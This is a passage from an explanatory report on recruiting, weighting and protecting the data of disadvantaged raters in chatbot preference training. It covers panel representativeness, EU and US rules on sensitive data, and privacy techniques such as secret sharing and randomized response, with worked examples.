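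These results are weaker evidence for quotas than they seem. The Hard and Soft Panels represent the same target population, so if representation explained the improvement, the Soft Panel should have shown most of it too, but the two smallest datasets did best. Every model received the same number of training steps, so training used each comparison about 20 times for the Hard Panel model and twice for the model trained on all raters. When Sana and colleagues trained the Hard Panel and census models for fewer steps, the order didn't change, but the Hard Panel model's training still used each comparison about 12 times. They also trained on only one draw of the panel, which may have been lucky. Training on 145 raters drawn without quotas would help show how much of the gain came from using a small dataset.

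The panel may not have represented poor Americans well either. It had no quota for income, and only 56 of its members were in the United States, so an unemployed South African could fill a place meant for an unemployed American. Each quota also covers only one trait, so a panel can have enough older people and enough unemployed people but no older unemployed people. Like pairwise calibration, a panel that matched the population perfectly would still give worse-off people no priority.

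### How well demographics predict ratings

Quotas and weights are useful only if people in the same category tend to want similar things. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model, Magistral Medium, came second among British people under 35 but tenth among those aged 55 and over. Some of these shifts may be noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were practically tied.

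Taubenfeld and colleagues found much less variation. In dilemmas about empathy, American raters, English raters and everyone else each chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Men and women also chose it at similar rates, though people under 35 chose it somewhat more often, at 47%. But similar averages can hide disagreement. If one group chooses the empathetic action in half of the dilemmas and another group chooses it in the other half, both will average 50% but disagree about every dilemma.

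The link between demographics and ratings also depends on the task. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, reports that group traits influence ratings on socially sensitive tasks but don't consistently explain differences on tasks such as judging whether two words are similar. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that demographics predicted ratings only weakly when people judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe. They predicted ratings better for toxic comments, and best for conversations between doctors and patients. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that ethnic background helped explain sharp splits over toxicity and hate speech. Income may also matter, since income groups partly separated when *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) mapped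 raters by how they labelled hate speech.

Groups of raters may differ only on certain texts, so a weak average effect can hide strong disagreement about a few questions. *Who and What?* (2026) therefore studies more than 300 features of the texts alongside up to 19 characteristics of the raters. This possibility is another reason to have raters compare answers about debt or housing rather than film reviews.

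Suppose demographics explain 5% of the variation in people's ratings. Two people in the same category then differ about 97% as much as two people picked at random, so matching the categories leaves nearly all of the variation uncontrolled. A representative panel can still be useful, because a group's raters can have the right average even if they disagree with each other. But if some of the uncontrolled variation also affects who joins a panel, that average will be wrong.

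### Poor people who join panels and poor people who don't

A poor person on a panel like PRISM's has a computer, fluent English and an hour to spare, while many poor people have none of these. Panel members may also know more about language models. In late 2023, only 10% of PRISM's participants said they weren't familiar with them at all.

Differences like these can make reweighting harmful. Suppose a quarter of a poor group are the kind of people who join panels, and 70% of them prefer answer A, compared with 40% of the rest of the group. The true figure for the group is 47.5%, but its raters suggest 70%. If 45% of other users prefer A, the developer's estimates for all users are as follows:

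| | Share of all users who prefer A |
|---|---|
| True figure | 45.5% |
| Unweighted estimate, with the group at 5% of raters | 46.3% |
| Reweighted estimate, with the group at 20% | 50.0% |

Here, reweighting increases the error from less than one point to 4.5 points, because it gives more influence to people who don't represent their group. Recruiting 5,000 more raters from the same panel would reduce the random error but leave this bias unchanged. The example is deliberately unfavourable to reweighting, which would help if the group's raters were closer to the rest of the group than other users are.

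A developer can test this by recruiting some people offline, for example through food banks, community centres or phone calls, and giving them the same comparisons as panel members with similar demographics. With 200 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, which is small enough to detect the 30-point gap in this example but not a 5-point gap. If the two groups answered similarly, the developer could rely on the cheaper panel with more confidence.

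### Whether raters may speak for others

Whether a developer needs worse-off raters depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about something the designers don't know, or have authority to decide how the system should behave.

If raters only extend the designers' judgment, they don't need to represent anyone. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were training the model to follow their own preferences. The researchers also favoured raters who agreed with them. Adding poor people to the pool would do little for poor users, because the new raters' job would be to imitate the researchers. A developer therefore has to check what raters were asked to do as well as who they were.

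If raters provide evidence, the right mix depends on what the evidence is about. The usual way to learn what a population prefers is to take a representative sample, and the calculations above show how far a small or unusual sample can mislead. For questions of fact, such as whether an answer would cause harm, Coyne argues that a wide range of experience matters more than correct proportions, because people in a particular situation may notice harms that outsiders miss. Someone who has lost benefits after missing a deadline may see at once that a chatbot's advice leaves the deadline out. A few such raters could reveal a serious fault, even though 50 would be too few to estimate their group's preferences precisely.

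Treating ratings as evidence also allows some people to rate answers for others. Coyne points out that some raters might be unusually good at judging what their community thinks. A debt adviser who sees hundreds of clients a year may know which explanations confuse them, and could rate answers for people who will never join a panel. But advisers may also favour the answers they would give themselves, so a developer should compare their ratings with some clients' ratings.

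Developers increasingly use language models as raters and might ask one to stand in for the missing people, but a model may not rate as those people would. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with human raters on four datasets of hateful, violent or otherwise harmful messages. All four models diverged systematically from raters in sub-Saharan Africa. The larger models were also more confident than the smaller ones when they chose a label that no human rater had chosen. The largest model had only eight billion parameters, so stronger models might do better, but a developer would need ratings from the missing group to find out.

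If raters have authority, nobody can replace them just by predicting their choices accurately. Coyne compares the raters to a small legislature and says their authority depends on random or representative selection, and probably also on the designers' agreement to be bound by the result. A company that draws a representative panel and then removes members who disagree with its staff would not meet these conditions. Coyne groups the method of Ramesh and colleagues with this view because they defend it as fair to every group. Yet a legislature normally gives its members equal votes, so a developer who gives worse-off raters more weight needs a further justification, such as the panel's own consent.

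Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each kind of judgment. Designers might decide a chatbot's tone themselves, treat ratings as evidence on whether medical advice is correct, and let a representative panel decide how the chatbot handles political controversies. The absence of poor raters would then matter little for tone but a great deal for political questions. Even if rich and poor people rated political answers identically, poor people could still object that others had decided for them.

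## What privacy protection allows

A developer who knows which users are poor, ill or lonely can train a chatbot to serve them better. A lender could use the same information to sell expensive loans to people in debt, and a fraudster could use it to find people who live alone. European law restricts some of the data a developer would want, and several technical methods let developers use group labels without seeing them.

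### How other people could misuse the data

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, describes how a courier company might track its employees' work phones. The company might notice that an employee visits a health clinic at lunchtime, infer a health condition and record it for use in promotion decisions, although the employee never mentioned being ill. A chatbot company could infer much more from conversations about symptoms and debts, and an employer or insurer who obtained its predictions could exclude people in the same way.

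Removing names gives small groups little protection. Someone who knows that a colleague is one of PRISM's 19 Nigerian-born participants might need only her age and marital status to find her ratings. Averages can also reveal one person's score. Suppose ten disabled users in a town have an average wellbeing of 4.0. One of them closes her account, and the average for the other nine is 4.2. The total has fallen from 40 to 37.8, so her score was 2.2. Publishing figures only for large groups wouldn't prevent this, because the same subtraction works for 1,000 people if the averages are exact enough.

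The EU's Digital Services Act already forbids one kind of exploitation by barring online platforms from using special category data, such as data on health or religion, to profile people for adverts. The European Data Protection Board explains in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that the ban applies even if the platform has valid grounds for processing the data. A platform therefore couldn't sell adverts aimed at people with depression, even if they had agreed to the use of that information. But the ban doesn't cover adverts aimed at people in debt, and a chatbot may not count as an online platform.

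### What a developer may ask

Article 9 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, prohibits processing data that reveal someone's ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify people, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Processing includes collecting and storing data, so a company needs an exception even to ask about ethnicity on its sign-up form.

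Income, wealth, education, age and sex aren't on the GDPR's Article 9 list of specially protected data. A developer can therefore ask whether someone skipped meals last month to save money by following the GDPR's ordinary rules, which require a legal basis, a stated purpose and no more data than the purpose needs. Asking whether that person is disabled requires an exception under Article 9. A developer who measures disadvantage by income and wealth, as Rawls does, mostly avoids Article 9, while one who counts poor health, as Parfit does, has to comply with it. Some records, such as disability benefit payments, fall under both sets of rules because they are income but also reveal something about health.

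The simplest exception is explicit consent for a specified purpose. A developer can explain to raters that it will give more weight to disabled people's choices, and ask them to agree to this use of their answers. Consent must be freely given, so a company that required users to state their ethnicity before using its chatbot would be in a weak legal position. Consent also covers only the people who give it, and people who are ashamed of their circumstances may refuse.

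### Traits that a developer infers

Article 9 still applies when a developer infers what people decline to say. Under current rules, a political opinion inferred from browsing history is protected, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the name of a person's partner can be sensitive, because it can reveal sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that Article 9's ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. So a developer who calculates from a surname and address that a user has an 86% chance of being Black, and stores the result, is probably processing special category data even if the user is white.

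It is much less clear when raw data become sensitive. A surname, a postcode or a question about fasting can all support an inference, and Verfassungsblog (2025) points out that with AI, everything can become relevant. In 2025, the European Commission considered limiting special protection to data that "directly reveal" a trait, according to a leaked draft. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* explains that information deduced through profiling would no longer have qualified automatically. The statement "I am Muslim" would still have been protected, but not a pattern of visits to a health clinic.

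Under that change, a developer would have needed consent to ask users about their health, for example, but could have inferred it from their conversations under the ordinary rules. The Commission dropped the change from its official proposal (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*). Anu Talus, the EDPB's chair, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

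The law restricts prediction more than any other method of sorting people, because users haven't consented to the guesses. But it mainly restricts guesses about ethnicity, health and religion, and limits guesses about income much less. This gives developers another reason to predict need directly instead of using ethnicity as a stand-in.

Groups found in preference data are usually safer. Membership of a cluster that likes short answers, for example, reveals nothing on the Article 9 list. But if the developer surveys some members and nine in ten are Muslim, a record that someone belongs to the cluster arguably reveals her religion. A developer can reduce this risk by asking about income and hardship but not about religion or health.

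### The exception for correcting bias

The EU's AI Act has a separate exception that doesn't depend on consent. In its original form, Article 10(5) allowed only providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring and education, to process special category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so its developer couldn't use the exception.

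The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced that provision with Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The new article also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and the organisations that deploy them. In the preamble, the European Union justifies this by describing bias correction as a substantial public interest, which is one of the grounds for an exception under Article 9.

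Outside high-risk systems, the bias must be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a puts particular emphasis on systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, which seems to describe a chatbot trained on users' reactions to its own answers. The developer must also meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
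2. The developer limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
4. No other party receives or gains access to the data.
5. The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The developer records in writing why it strictly needed these data and why other data could not achieve the same aim.

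The first condition favours methods that don't sort people. If test questions in several languages and dialects reveal the fault, the developer will struggle to show that it also needed data on users' ethnicity. Article 4a also doesn't require companies to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk, so a chatbot company can choose not to measure such gaps without breaching the article.

Data protection authorities influenced the final wording. The Commission had proposed requiring only that processing be "necessary" for high-risk systems, and "necessary and proportionate" for others. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, issued in January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, supported the extension in principle because no list of high-risk systems can include every system that might harm people. But they wanted to keep the test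 of strict necessity, limit the exception to sufficiently serious risks and add concrete examples. Lawmakers restored strict necessity, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes.

They also added to the preamble the example of biased scoring tools that stop some groups from getting public permits or licences. Giving wrong medical advice to speakers of a minority dialect might be comparably serious, but writing film reviews at a length some group dislikes almost certainly wouldn't be.

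### Whether lasting priority counts as correction

Neither the regulation nor the joint opinion settles whether a developer can use Article 4a to give a group extra weight indefinitely. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reports that the Commission and the EDPB have been preparing joint guidelines that will cover bias detection, and these may address the question. For now, any answer is an interpretation, but the deletion duty suggests that correction is meant to be temporary.

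Suppose a chatbot answers 60% of disabled users' questions correctly and 90% of everyone else's. A developer who gives disabled people's data more weight until both figures are 90% has corrected a bias, and must then delete the labels showing who is disabled. Prioritarian weighting would still need those labels, because disabled people would keep their extra weight if their lives were still harder than other people's, but there would be no obvious bias left to correct. A worst-group objective has a similar problem because some group nearly always has the lowest score. Article 4a therefore fits the aim of helping people whom the model serves worst much better than the aim of helping those who are worst off in life.

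A developer could reply that a gap may return with each new version of the model, and that a system trained on its own users' reactions needs regular checks. This is a reasonable argument for collecting labels again or for setting a retention period that covers several versions, but a weaker one for keeping the labels indefinitely.

*PAFO* uses group information only in training, so its developer could meet the deletion duty by deleting the labels afterwards and still keep the improved model. The methods of Ramesh and colleagues and of Brodkey and colleagues need a user's group whenever the chatbot answers her. If that group is defined by ethnicity or health, Article 4a is unlikely to permit using these methods in a permanent service, and the developer would probably need users' explicit consent. Consent can cover lasting priority because it isn't limited to correcting bias. Priority based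 on income alone needs neither consent under Article 9 nor Article 4a, though the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply.

### Pending changes and American rules

The EU is also considering amending the GDPR itself. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position in October 2026, but the Parliament had not yet adopted one. The existing rules therefore still apply.

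One proposed exception would allow some processing of sensitive data in AI development. The law firm Stevens & Bolton describes its scope as "incidental and residual" data. That could include a user's remark about her illness that remains in a large training set, but probably not an ethnicity label the developer collected on purpose. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the changes would weaken protection for explicit and inferred sensitive data, particularly in large and opaque systems.

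Another proposal could matter more for predicting poverty. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), citing the privacy campaign group noyb, reports that the change would presume companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI, which would usually let them do so without consent. This would remove much of the doubt about whether a developer has a legal basis for estimating users' income from old conversations. The group opposes the amendment and may read it more broadly than courts would.

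In the United States, the rules vary by sector and by state. The ban on collecting race for credit cards and car loans, for example, limits lenders but not chatbot companies in general. Virginia's consumer privacy law, in force since 2023, requires companies to get consent before processing data that reveal ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or a health diagnosis. Colorado's privacy rules also cover inferences about such traits. Neither state lists income as sensitive, so American developers, too, can ask about or predict poverty more freely than ethnicity.

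### Labels that the developer can't read

To measure how well a model serves each group, a developer can leave volunteers' group labels with an independent trust. The developer would send the trust the model's loss for each volunteer, identified only by a code, and receive only the average loss for each group.

The trust's independence matters legally. According to Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026), the EDPB's July 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation treat the same data as personal for an organisation that can identify people and anonymous for an independent recipient that can't. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the Council wants to add a similar principle to the GDPR. But if the developer can identify the people, the data remain personal for a contractor who works on the developer's instructions. Paying another company to store the labels therefore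 doesn't take them outside the GDPR.

The trust probably couldn't rely on Article 4a either, because it covers only providers and deployers of AI systems and forbids them to share the data with others. The trust would need the volunteers' explicit consent.

Encryption can reduce the need to trust any single organisation. In one approach, called secret sharing, a user's phone splits her label (1 if she belongs to the group, 0 if she doesn't) into two numbers and sends one to each of two separately run servers. The phone picks the first number at random between 0 and 999, and chooses the second so that the last three digits of their sum give the label. Neither server can work out the label from its number alone.

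| User | True label | Loss, in tenths | Number sent to server A | Number sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 9 | 412 | 589 |
| Second | 0 | 5 | 87 | 913 |
| Third | 1 | 7 | 650 | 351 |

Both servers have each user's loss. Each server multiplies the numbers it received by the corresponding losses, adds up the results and keeps the last three digits. Server A gets 693 and server B gets 323, which add up to 1,016. The last three digits give the group's total loss, 16 (9 + 7). Adding up the numbers without multiplying them gives 149 and 853, whose sum ends in 002, so the group has two members. Its average loss is therefore 0.8, calculated without revealing its members to either server.

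A worst-group objective could use this average to determine which group needs more weight. To apply the weight without revealing the labels, the servers would have to do the same multiplication for every adjustment to the model, which would take far more computation for a large model. The protection also fails if the two operators compare their numbers, and it doesn't stop anyone from working out a person's score by comparing the averages before and after she leaves.

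The law is uncertain too. Article 4a requires privacy-preserving measures, which favours secret sharing, but it also bars other parties from accessing the data. The article doesn't settle whether a company that holds only random-looking numbers has such access.

### Adding noise to each label

Randomized response protects a label before it leaves the user's phone. Stanley Warner proposed the idea in 1965 for surveys that ask embarrassing questions. In a common version for two groups, the phone reports the user's true group with probability

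e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and the other group the rest of the time. The number ε sets the level of privacy, and a lower value gives more protection. At ε = 1, the phone reports the truth 73% of the time. Suppose 10% of users are disabled. If a thief steals the file and finds that it lists someone as disabled, the chance that she really is disabled rises only from 10% to 23%.

Noise in reported group membership also makes differences between groups look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have average wellbeing of 5.8 and 6.2. If 27% of the people who report belonging to each group actually belong to the other, the averages for the reported groups are about 5.91 and 6.09. The measured gap is about 0.18, or 46% of the true gap of 0.4.

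The developer can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 0.46. This correction is safer here than with proxies such as surnames, because the phone makes errors at random and at a known rate. However, the division also makes the random error in the estimate 2.16 times as large. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so offsetting this increase takes 2.16², or nearly five, times as many people.

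The increase is much larger for small groups. The table shows roughly how many people a developer would need in total for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4, if wellbeing has a standard deviation of 2 within each group and the developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Group's share of users | True labels | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 | 960 | 3,700 |
| 10% | 2,200 | 3,500 | 24,500 |
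| 1% | 20,000 | 130,000 | 1,900,000 |

Setting ε to 3 means far fewer reports are needed for the same precision, but it gives much less protection. The phone sends the true label 95% of the time, and a stolen record listing someone as disabled raises the probability that she is disabled from 10% to 69%. Collecting repeated reports also weakens the protection, because anyone who sees many independently randomized reports from the same phone can work out the true label. The phone should therefore randomize its answer once and keep sending the same one.

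Randomized labels are better suited to measuring gaps than to directing a training objective. At ε = 1, 32% of users would report belonging to a group that contains only 10% of them, and fewer than a quarter of those reports would be true. A worst-group objective that treated the reports as accurate would give most of its weight to people outside the group. The methods of Wang and colleagues can account for random errors, but even the better one was of little use when 50% of labels were wrong. With three groups, ε = 1 already makes 42% of labels wrong.

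A noisy label probably still counts as special category data in the EU, since the Court of Justice doesn't require the information to be correct, so a developer would still have to get consent or rely on Article 4a. But the noise affects what a developer can call strictly necessary. A company with hundreds of millions of users might collect 1.9 million randomized answers, and would then find it hard to justify asking for true ones. A company with 50,000 users couldn't use randomized answers to measure a gap for a group that makes up 1% of them, so it would have a stronger case for collecting true labels. But that group would have only 500 members, who would be among the easiest to identify if the data leaked.
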